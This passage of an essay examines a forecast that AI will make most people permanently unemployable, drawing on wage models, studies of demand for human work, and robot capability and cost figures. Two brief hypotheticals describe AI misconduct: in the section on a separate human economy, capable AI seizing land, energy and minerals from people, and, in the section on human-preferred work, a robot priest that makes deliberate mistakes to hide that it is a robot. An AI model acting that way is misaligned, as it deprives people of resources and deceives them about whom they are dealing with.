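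Smith is the best-known optimist about wages, but his own position is also more cautious than his title. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and that they depend on some limit that affects AI but not people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If energy were the only thing limiting the supply of computing, AI's owners might bid up energy prices until other people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts this will happen, partly because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons other than energy, but he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy or land.

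### What a low wage would buy

Whether a person could live on 10 cents an hour depends on prices. In the example, a report costs 2 cents, so someone who teaches for an hour can buy five reports, whereas working alone they could have written only one in that time. If producing bread and houses took only computing and human work, they would become cheap too, and a person earning 10 cents an hour might live better than they do now.

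Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, which the discussion of retraining drew on, contains a general version of this argument. Restrepo assumes that AI can in principle do every kind of work, given enough computing, and that the amount of computing grows without limit. Firms then eventually automate all the work that economic growth depends on. In the simplest case, where that includes every kind of work, the economy's output is

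Y = A(Q + C)

where Q is the amount of computing, C is the amount it would take to replace all human work, and A is what one unit of computing adds to output. A person whose work would take c units to replace earns A × c. The teacher's hour would take a twentieth of a unit, so at 2 dollars a unit the wage is 10 cents. The work that firms leave to people because it isn't worth the computing pays even less than this formula gives.

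Restrepo also explains why trade doesn't protect human wages in the way Ricardo's examples might suggest. If AI did one half of the essential work and people did the other, only the AI half would keep growing, and the shortage of human work would limit total output. Using computing for both halves would therefore produce more. In Ricardo's terms, AI is like a country so large that it makes every product itself and sets the prices at which everyone else trades.

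The labour share in this economy is C/(Q + C), which tends to zero as computing grows, though that could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, people would still earn nearly all income with today's computers. The labour share would fall sooner if AI were much more efficient than a brain.

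Wages also don't have to fall to near zero when labour's share of output does, if output per worker grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages can be highest when labour's share is well below 100 percent, because a smaller share of a much larger output may be worth more.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a rough idea of when AI would lower wages. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch from people to AI when people become relatively more expensive. More AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of a larger total income and are better off. Lin expects AI to do almost anything a person can, which would make people and AI close to interchangeable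 and probably put the elasticity far above 3.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people did before. If they produced more there than they had earned in the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already put workers where they add most to output, so the move can't increase it, and the group must already earn at least as much in the AI economy as they could in the zone. This holds for workers as a whole, but some individuals, such as a highly paid surgeon, could still lose a great deal.

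If AI also does scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that wages keep rising, because wages are tied to what each unit of computing can produce, and discoveries increase that amount. For example, if computing grew by 20 percent a year and technology by 10 percent (both invented numbers), output would grow by about 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. Labour's share of income would still go to zero, but few people would call workers whose wages were rising unemployable.

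Restrepo acknowledges an important gap in the argument about the zone, which is that it assumes only computing and human skill are scarce. People in the zone would also need fields, fuel and building materials, and AI firms would compete with them for these. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that combined income could rise because landowners earn more, while people who have only their labour to sell end up much worse off.

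### A race between automation and investment

Restrepo's result about total wages also assumes an economy that had no computing to begin with and nothing else that works like capital. Korinek and Suh do include capital, and wages in their model can fall a long way. None of the small tasks into which they divide work easily makes up for a lack of another, and machines can do only those below the automation frontier. If K is the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, workers earn more than machines as long as

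K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Once automation passes this point, the overcrowding described earlier begins, and some people have to compete directly with machines. Output becomes Y = A(K + L), so an extra worker adds as much as an extra unit of capital, and wages fall to A.

With ten units of capital per worker, the point comes when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, about 91 percent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 percent. Wages could therefore peak shortly before they collapse, so good wages over the next few years would be weak evidence against Lin's forecast.

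In Korinek and Suh's model, if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages eventually fall to A, the model's productivity parameter, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation after 20 years and after 5 years. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years.

If there is no maximum, the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. More capital makes workers scarcer and raises their pay, while more automation makes them less scarce. The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formulas for long-run wage growth to the parameter values from their simulations.

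| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| more than 18% | none, after a fall to A |

Wages are unlikely to grow by 18 percent a year, but the pattern is informative. Faster automation helps workers up to a point because it makes the economy more productive. Beyond that point, the benefit shrinks, and eventually investors can't build machines fast enough to keep workers scarce.

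The wage falls sharply to A, but A is above zero. With the same parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50, a drop of almost two thirds. Someone earning 60,000 dollars a year would end up with about 21,000 dollars, which is poverty in an expensive city but much more than 10 cents an hour. Smith also pointed out that the model predicts a severe but partial collapse.

The 21,000 dollars offers little comfort, however, because Korinek and Suh made a worker and a unit of capital equally productive to keep the model simple. The model doesn't determine whether the final wage would cover the cost of living, which is the difference between low pay and the unemployability Lin forecasts. It does support Lin's claim that the change would be permanent. If machines can do every task, no amount of investment brings back the scarcity that made human labour valuable, and wages rise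 again only if technology improves.

### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that wages could fall so low that a person couldn't buy enough food. He starts with a standard formula for output,

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital. Wages equal what one more worker would add, which works out as a·Y/L. Because a is less than 1, adding workers without adding capital reduces the wage. AI that can do any job is in effect a vast number of extra workers, and Barnett thinks it could multiply much faster than railways or factories. If a is 0.5, then a hundred times as much labour with the same capital reduces wages by 90 percent.

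But capital would grow too, and AI could help to build it. If a and b add up to 1, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital leaves wages unchanged. For a lasting fall in wages, something essential has to be in fixed supply. Barnett adds land to the formula as an example. Suppose the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.4 for capital and 0.1 for land, and the amount of land is fixed. Wages then fall by 37 percent if labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, and by 75 percent if both grow a millionfold.

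Those falls are surprisingly mild, and better technology could easily outweigh them. A 58 percent improvement would cancel the first one. But under this formula, landowners always get 10 percent of income, however scarce land becomes. In reality, people can't easily eat less when land becomes expensive, so landowners could end up with much more than 10 percent, leaving much less for workers.

Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years after AI can do everything. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so progress must eventually slow. Scarce land and energy would then push wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. In those days hunger put a floor under wages, because when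 pay fell too low people died and labour became scarcer. AI would remove that floor, since it could keep working for the price of its electricity.

The argument shows convincingly that wages can't grow forever. It is much less informative about this century, because an economy might take a very long time to reach those limits. Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

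Korinek and Suh found that a fixed resource can matter much sooner. In one of their scenarios, machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise forever. When they added a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about ten years and workers were no longer scarce after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so investment falls behind automation. This version of the model is rather pessimistic because it leaves out all technological improvement other than automation.

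Workers can lose out even when land is plentiful if owners move their capital to production that needs no people. Suppose a workshop's output depends equally on its workers and its tools, and investors can instead put their money into fully automated factories. If the return in the factories doubles, investors will take tools out of the workshop until the return on the remaining ones has doubled too. In the standard formula, they remove three quarters of the tools, and the workers' wages halve. If returns in the factories keep rising, the workers' wages approach zero.

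In the forum discussion *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”*, a commenter noted that workers in an example of this kind would be far better off if they separated themselves from the rest of the economy. That is true if the tools stay with the workers, but if investors own the tools, only a law could keep them there.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether full automation would lower wages. In a survey of research on the subject, Trammell and Korinek conclude that output would soar and workers' share of income would plummet, but wages could rise or fall. The outcome for wages depends on the importance of natural resources, whether output keeps pace as the economy expands, and which technologies improve fastest. Trammell (2025) also wrote in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that we can learn little from economic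 theory alone about how full automation would affect familiar economic variables.

### Are people like horses?

People who expect human labour to become worthless often point to horses. Polemic Paine dates the peak of the world's horse population to around 1915, shortly before the internal combustion engine replaced them. This happened even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, just as the person in the example has one in lessons.

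Smith's explanation is that horses competed with motor vehicles for scarce resources. Horses in cities needed stables on expensive land and people to look after them, and their owners could make more money by using the land and labor for something else. Food was less of a problem because it was getting cheaper. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1930 as in 1910, but the work was no longer worth what the horse cost to keep. Lin forecasts much the same for people, except that he expects the state to pay for their upkeep.

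Polemic Paine objects that a horse owned nothing and could trade with no one, but people whom AI's owners have no use for could still cut hair, teach children and grow vegetables for each other. This difference is real because people would still want food and haircuts after employers stopped hiring them, whereas the demand for a horse's work came entirely from humans. People can also vote, and Smith thinks most governments would step in long before AI's demand for energy starved anyone.

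A less convincing reply is that AI's owners have to keep paying people because their money has to go somewhere. Polemic Paine finds that all the money a firm saves by replacing an accountant eventually becomes somebody's income. This is correct as accounting, but the income needn't go to workers. The owner of a data centre could buy robots from the owner of a robot factory, who then spends the money on computing, and the money could circulate like this for a long time without becoming anyone's wages.

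### A separate human economy

Polemic Paine says people who can't find jobs in the AI economy could make a living by working for each other, unless AI's owners also held the land, water and energy. The reply is strong but incomplete. Nobody needs an AI company's permission to teach a neighbour's child, but leaving some land in other people's hands isn't enough to ensure they can make a living this way.

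Suppose a family can grow 2,000 dollars' worth of food a year on a field, and a company that wants the field for solar panels will pay 5,000 dollars a year for it. If the family rents the field, the company outbids them and they lose their living. If they own it, they do better by renting it to the company and buying their food, so they live comfortably on the rent instead of farming. Either way the field leaves the human economy, so a separate economy that supports people without property would need land that the law reserves for it, or land so poor that no machine could make better use of it.

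People in the separate economy would also have to keep buying from each other. A teacher and a hairdresser can trade lessons for haircuts without any outside money. But if the hairdresser gets 10 cents from elsewhere, she can buy a lesson from the AI instead, and the teacher loses a customer. The state support Lin expects would give everyone that money. It would keep people fed, but it would also shift their spending towards whatever AI produces cheaply, unless they preferred to deal with a human.

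Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a more extreme version in which AI systems control their own capital. If these systems respect human property, a slow-growing human economy could continue beside a fast-growing AI one, though its share of the total would shrink towards zero. They warn that the two economies may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI might then take these resources.

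A separate economy could probably give many people something to do and some of them a modest living, especially where land is cheap. It would help least those who rent in a city and own very little.

### What Lin's conclusion requires

Almost everyone would become permanently unemployable only if several conditions held together. Machines would have to be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, or automation would have to outpace investment indefinitely. Computing and robots would have to become so cheap that replacing a person's work costs less than that person needs to live on. Food, housing and energy would have to fall in price more slowly, if at all, which probably requires AI to compete for the land and energy used to produce them. Technological improvements would have to raise wages too little to make up for this. People without property would also have to lack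 protected land or capital with which to work for each other, and too few customers would have to insist on a human.

The press accounts give no argument from Lin for any of these except the first, though that doesn't make them unlikely. If AI becomes as capable as he expects, very cheap replacements for most human work seem quite probable. It is much less clear that living costs would stay high while wages fell, and a forecaster would have to be confident about both to call the outcome "very likely". Barnett, who has argued at length that wages are likely to collapse, puts the chance at 2 in 3 over a century. He would presumably give Lin's outcome somewhat higher odds, because his threshold is a lower wage than Lin's: someone can earn enough to eat and still not be able to pay rent. Lin also set no deadline, which gives his outcome more time to happen. Even so, the economics doesn't support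 odds as high as "very likely".

The forecast's claim that the change will be permanent is easier to defend than its claim that people will be unemployable. Once machines can do every kind of work, nothing in these models makes human labour scarce again. Wages could still recover if technology kept improving, and Smith thinks a job such as doctor might pass from people to AI and back within a decade. But a worker who loses out because computing has become cheap has little reason to expect its price to rise later.

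Wages could also be very low but not zero. Lin's claim that people will have "no hope of ever finding employment again" would then be literally false, because somebody would still pay 10 cents for a lesson. But nobody could live on 10 cents an hour, so people would still be unemployable. Even that job might not exist. A legal minimum wage of 10 dollars would make it illegal whenever computing rented for less than 200 dollars an hour. The desk, the payroll and the manager's time would also cost far more than 10 cents, so the employer might lose money even on someone who worked for free.

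Most people with any other income would also turn such a job down. Growiec and colleagues note that whether a collapsing labour share leads to unemployment depends partly on how many people are willing to work for any wage at all. If the state pays everyone enough to live on, almost nobody will spend a day teaching for 80 cents, except perhaps those who enjoy it. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most people could be much better off after wages collapse if they have income from other sources. They would still be unemployable in Lin's sense.

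## Work that might stay human because buyers or laws require it

In the lesson example, an AI gives lessons as good as a person's for 10 cents, so nobody pays a person more than that. This assumes that customers don't care who teaches them. If parents will pay 30 dollars for an hour with a person who knows their child, the AI's price doesn't limit the teacher's wage. Other jobs could stay human because the law requires a person to do them, or because people want someone to be answerable when things go wrong. Lin's forecast can be right only if such work is too rare, or too badly paid, to support more than a few people.

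### When the customer is paying for a person

The economist Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people still spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching programs, even though computers have played better than any human for decades. Polemic Paine gives the example of a Patek Philippe watch, which keeps worse time than a £10 Casio and costs as much as a decent car. He thinks "made by a human" could become a similar selling point. But most people who want to know the time buy something like the Casio, so buyers can keep paying a very large premium in a market that employs very few people.

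In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They argue that these jobs can last once machines do them more cheaply only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine is at least as good, and have enough income to pay for one.

At present, people can easily tell a robot priest from a human one. Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has a robot priest called Mindar, which swivels to make eye contact and clasps its hands in prayer. Researchers writing in Scientific American surveyed people leaving the temple, who rated Mindar as less credible than the human monks. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than a human priest does and deliberately makes a few mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot. The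 survey doesn't show how people would respond to a robot like that, but a law requiring machines to identify themselves would help human priests.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a much larger group of jobs, which he calls the relational sector. It includes all work in which the human is part of what the customer values, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

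Starbucks could respond this way because the customers who liked the baristas were also paying for the coffee. In a hospital or a school, an insurer or a government often pays, and may care more about the cost than about whether the patient or pupil had a person to talk to. A patient's preference for a human nurse therefore protects the nurse's job only if the patient can get the payer to take it into account. The sociologist Allison Pugh studied doctors, chaplains and others whose work depends on "seeing the other and having the other feel seen". She told the Stanford Center on Longevity that automation and employers' drive for efficiency are already breaking this work down.

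### Being good at politics and being allowed to hold office

According to Free Press Journal, Lin gave politics as an example of a field in which AI will match or surpass the best human experts. Even if an AI became better than any senator at drafting bills and finding compromises, it could not sit in the US Senate, because the Constitution requires senators to be citizens aged at least 30. But this rule protects only the senator's own job. A senator could take every speech and every vote from an AI and stay in office, while the researchers and speechwriters who used to help would lose their jobs.

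The number of jobs a law protects depends on what it requires the person to do. Suppose a doctor must approve every prescription, and AI reduces the time this takes from 20 minutes to 2. Unless patients want more prescriptions, this work now needs only a tenth as many doctors. A rule that a nursery must have one adult for every four toddlers protects far more jobs, because the nursery needs the same number of adults however much AI it uses.

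Laws that reserve work for people can also change, and some are harder to justify than others. Governments license drivers and doctors mainly to keep the public safe. Once a machine is safer, the same reason favours letting it do the work, and perhaps eventually keeping people out. Korinek and Juelfs expect that self-driving vehicles may kill far fewer people than human drivers do, and that well-calibrated artificial judges might be more accurate and humane than human ones. They suggest it may come to seem "brutish" to insist on a worse human service. This is convincing for drivers but less so for lawmakers. Elections exist partly so that people can choose one of their own to govern them and remove that person later, and an AI wouldn't be one of their own even if it had a better record on the economy.

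The wish to hold someone accountable probably protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because the accountable party doesn't have to be the one who does the work. Although a court can't imprison software as it can a negligent surgeon, a company that runs an AI surgeon could pay damages for its mistakes, much as a carmaker pays for faulty brakes. This arrangement would need an owner and an insurer, but not a human surgeon.

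### Two replies to Lin

The GOLIKEHELLMACHINE post accuses Lin of confusing jobs with work. Its author has worked in training and operations for more than two decades, in places from call centres to factories. The post argues that typing pools and switchboards disappear but the work continues, just as better mousetraps have not put exterminators out of business. It also argues that researchers like Lin hardly notice work that a language model can't do, such as emptying the bins at Anthropic's office, maintaining its lifts or growing its coffee. The author's current workplace displays things people have flushed down the toilet, including blankets and bricks, and the author expects that humans will always have to clean up after themselves.

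This is good evidence that a language model alone can't replace most of the workforce. Lin's caution about robots suggests that he agrees, so the two disagree mainly about how soon robots will be good enough. The distinction between jobs and work barely weakens his forecast. When AI agents take over a call centre, calls still get answered, but the people who used to answer them lose their pay. The main complaint in the rest of the post is that people who make such forecasts don't respect work that can't be automated. That may be fair, but a cleaner who deserves respect can still lose a contract to a cheaper machine.

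Werdmuller also calls the forecast a one-dimensional view of humanity that reduces people's efforts to measures of productivity, and he writes that AI can't produce a poem that speaks to the heart. Even if he is right about poems, the difference protects jobs only where customers notice it and pay for it, and very few poets earn a living from poetry now.

His stronger point about employment is that replacing a worker is "an entirely human decision", so companies, unions and legislatures can choose differently. But a single employer has less freedom than this suggests. Suppose two firms charge 100 dollars for the same service and spend 60 of it on wages, and one replaces its staff with AI that costs 10 dollars. That firm can cut its price to 50 dollars and make the same profit on each sale. The other then has to do the same, find customers who will pay twice as much for human service, or close.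 In a competitive market, the outcome therefore depends mostly on what customers will pay extra for and on any law that binds both firms.

### Would people go on preferring humans?

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested what people pay for human work by asking them to bid for art prints. The prints differed in their stated level of AI involvement and in whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but 21 percent to that of AI-generated art. Imas explains that AI involvement makes a work feel reproducible, however few copies there are said to be.

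Suppose both kinds of print are worth 100 dollars when there are many copies. A single copy is then worth 144 dollars if a human made it and 121 dollars if an AI did. The buyer will pay 23 dollars more for the human's work, so the artist can compete only if the print costs at most 23 dollars more to make than the AI's. The preference is real, but 23 dollars wouldn't cover many hours of an artist's time. The result is also hard to extend to nurses and teachers, as Imas does, because exclusivity isn't usually why patients want a nurse.

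People also want humans to be involved in decisions about them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), people chose between hiring processes run by AI alone and ones involving a human. Of the 1,911 respondents who saw both kinds, 77 percent chose the ones involving a human at a higher rate. Each respondent made only eight choices, so chance may have hidden the same preference in some of the other 23 percent. Respondents whom an AI had assessed before preferred human involvement about as much as everyone else, which suggests that the preference doesn't disappear once people have experienced AI assessment. But an employer could satisfy it with one recruiter who briefly reviews a thousand decisions a day.

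Some of the reluctance to use AI comes from distrust, which could fade as AI proves reliable. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which tasks people would hand to AI, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for such a service. The odds ratio for a monthly payment was 1.52, so if half of one group would pay, about 60 percent of a group one step higher on the trust scale would. Trust was not clearly related to how much they would pay. This correlation can't show that rising trust would cause more people to pay, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who avoids AI today values human work for its own sake.

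In some services the human is a drawback. The Forethought essay says many people prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and predicts that nearly everyone will in the long run, especially once the car comes with a robot to carry the bags.

Young people's use of AI for company may be the hardest evidence for Imas to explain, because that is where a preference for humans ought to be strongest. In a 2026 survey of more than 16,000 young people by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, a third said they had an AI companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). A survey in 11 countries by Young life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share. Most of those with a companion found it easier to open up to it than to certain friends or family members (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young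 people have an AI companion*, 2026).

But about 93 percent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion also have human friends. The results are more worrying for therapists, who, unlike friends, charge for listening. A teenager who already finds it easier to confide in software than in an uncle will probably be harder to persuade at thirty that she needs a human therapist. Neither survey asked people to choose between an AI and a paid human at realistic prices. Asking that every year would be the best way to find out whether the preference for humans is fading.

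### How many people could live on this work?

According to Imas, nearly 50 million people work in the more relational parts of the American economy, including education, care and hospitality. That is roughly a third of the total workforce of about 145 million implied by Manning and Aguirre's figures. It overstates the number of protected jobs, because these industries also employ billing clerks and dishwashers whom customers never meet. The number is much lower if we count only work in which the performance itself is the product. According to the Forethought essay, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and their wages less than 0.6 percent. If all wages come to about 60 percent of GDP, the sector's wages are around 1 percent of the country's pay, enough for 1.5 million jobs at the average wage.

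For a rough figure in between, suppose that customers value the human in half of the 50 million jobs, and that half of those customers keep paying for a human when a machine is far cheaper. That leaves 12.5 million jobs, or 9 percent of the workforce. If the country grew richer and bought three times as much of this work, the total would be about 37 million jobs, or 26 percent. All three assumptions are guesses, and different ones could easily double or halve the result.

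Imas argues that demand for such work would grow. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on some things and a smaller share on others, and he cites research attributing more than three quarters of past shifts between industries to this effect. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, he expects their spending to become more like that of the rich today. He accepts that labour's share of national income may still fall.

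Trammell replies that this compares rich and poor people choosing from the same goods, whereas AI will also invent new ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their extra money on singers. A thousand years later, people are much richer but still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors created new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Enjoying human work also takes time, so however cheap a concert becomes, people may skip it if a machine offers something they would enjoy more that evening.

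But Trammell's argument is about labour's share of income, and a small share of a very large income can be enough to employ many people. Suppose a country has 100 workers, a national income of 20 million dollars and a living wage of 50,000 dollars a year. The table shows how many workers could earn a living from services provided by people if all spending on those services went to wages.

| National income | 1% spent on human services | 5% spent | 10% spent |
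|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 workers | 20 workers | 40 workers |
| Three times as large | 12 workers | 60 workers | all 100 |
| Ten times as large | 40 workers | all 100 | all 100 |

If income tripled, employing 26 of the 100 workers would take only 2.2 percent of that income. An economy that AI has made much richer could therefore afford many human workers, as long as rents and other living costs didn't rise as fast as its income.

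But displaced workers could crowd into this work, as they could into the trades. If all 100 compete for the money, they earn 13,000 dollars each, which is too little to live on. Licences, personal reputations or a minimum wage could keep pay up for the people who get the jobs. The state support that Lin expects could also keep pay up, because people who would rather not work could afford to stop. Fewer people would then compete for the jobs, and some of them would become employable again.

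Human service workers would spend part of their pay outside the sector, so it also needs customers with other income. These could be people living on benefits, the owners of AI, or governments, which already pay for much of teaching and care. Polemic Paine compares the AI owners to the Medici, who used their banking fortune to employ painters, gilders and marble cutters in Florence. Trammell is less hopeful about them. He notes that the very rich also compete by founding rocket companies and by trying to own more capital than each other, and that neither would employ many people once machines can build the rockets.

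Getting one of these jobs might depend less on ability than on knowing the right people. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier fears that a society built on relationships would resemble earlier ones in which work brought no status, such as the court of Louis XIV or the Italian-American West End of Boston in the 1950s. People there spent much of their time gossiping and policing each other's behaviour, and were wary of outsiders. Her examples are mostly about how people lived rather than how they were hired, but they suggest that a newcomer to a city, or anyone who isn't very likeable, could find it harder to earn a living than the total number of jobs implies.

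If the range of 9 to 26 percent is roughly right, "pretty much all" is an exaggeration for the United States, although at least 74 percent of its workers would still need another source of income. Lin's claim was about the whole world, and it looks stronger outside the United States. Imas says that his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change, and that the outlook is more worrying for countries that make standard goods for rich ones. A garment worker in Bangladesh gains very little if customers in Ohio start spending more on human company, because they will mostly buy it from people nearby.

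## Why replacing physical labour takes robots, factories and power

Customers' preferences and licensing laws protect some jobs, but many more, such as laying bricks and sewing shirts, are safe for now because no machine can do them well and cheaply enough. Lin expects physical work to last longer because companies first need better robots and then billions of them.

The length of the delay depends on how soon robots become good enough, how quickly companies can get parts and build factories, and how much electricity is available. Robots have to improve first, because nobody will pay for a factory that makes ten million robots a year until customers want them.

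### What robots could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Carolina Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable model of this kind. DeepMind tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

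DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. A 96 percent success rate would be much weaker evidence if it came from 25 attempts than if it came from 10,000.

One online commenter quoted in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) thought the 4 percent of attempts that fail were what mattered on an assembly line. How much they matter depends on how long each failure takes to fix and how many people it holds up. If a robot picks one bracket a minute and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the robot fails about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Fixing those failures takes 38 minutes, so one person could look after 12 robots. But if each failure stops the line while hundreds of people wait, even one a day may be too many. Longer jobs also fail more often, because a robot that gets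 each of ten steps right 96 percent of the time completes all ten only 66 percent of the time.

The model's results on other tasks were mixed. 智东西 reported that it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The dustpan success rate is too low for paid cleaning work. But the earlier model never succeeded at the dustpan or toolbox tasks, so a list of things robots can't do may go out of date quickly.

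Robots may not need specialised models for long. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This partly supports the argument in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot. Operating a machine from a distance is itself a remote job. If Lin is right about when AI will match the best experts, software good enough for most physical work could arrive at about the same time.

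The argument doesn't cover the robot's body, though. Even the most skilled human operator couldn't thread a needle with a clumsy gripper, and a simulation can leave out worn joints and wet floors. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, said in a May 2026 press release that mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose helpers in factories or homes would not happen in the near or medium term. But it expects factories to adopt AI widely in conventional industrial robots over the next five to ten years.

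Even a robot that works well can take years to spread. Waymo's driverless taxis gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026 and, by the company's own analysis, had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But a participant in an Asterisk discussion, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, expected Waymo to need years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

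That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets.

The pause is partly evidence about the cars' ability, since most human drivers know what a row of patrol cars across the road means. Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so a fault in a few of them is a reason to stop them all, whereas when a human driver makes this mistake, the police stop only that driver. This difference between robots and people could slow automation in many other places. A hospital that relied on one robot model for all its cleaning, for example, would have a similar problem.

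### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Companies installed just over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If the stock kept growing by 9 percent a year, it would take about 61 years to reach a billion robots. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to another IFR release (2026).

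For comparison, roughly 3.5 billion people in the world have a job.

Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements very precisely, so they can't leave the factory and do jobs like plumbing. Most people have humanoid robots in mind for that work, but there are far fewer of them. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025, and Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) gives its figures by maker. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone in *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Its latest figures, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), are more than 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the first nine months.

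Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) put global shipments in the first half of the year at 19,100. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported that a Chinese industry committee had counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

Few of these robots replace workers. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing received 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots combined. Factories install about that many industrial robots every two and a half days.

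Robots will also have to become cheaper. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that a humanoid robot cost about 100,000 dollars when companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025), he assumed the cost would fall by 20 percent each time production doubled, as it did for solar energy. A robot would then cost less than 10,000 dollars once output reached about 13 million a year. But Todd noted that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. At 5 percent, a robot would still cost about 59,000 dollars at that output.

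A robot that lasts for 15,000 hours of work costs $6.67 an hour if its price is $100,000, and 67 cents an hour if its price is $10,000, before electricity and repairs. The higher hourly cost is much less than an American builder earns, so a humanoid that could do a builder's job would sell well even at today's price. The lower one is close to the pay of many garment workers in Bangladesh. Lin's forecast covers nearly everyone on Earth, so for it to come true, robots would have to cost something like $10,000.

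### The arithmetic of a billion robots

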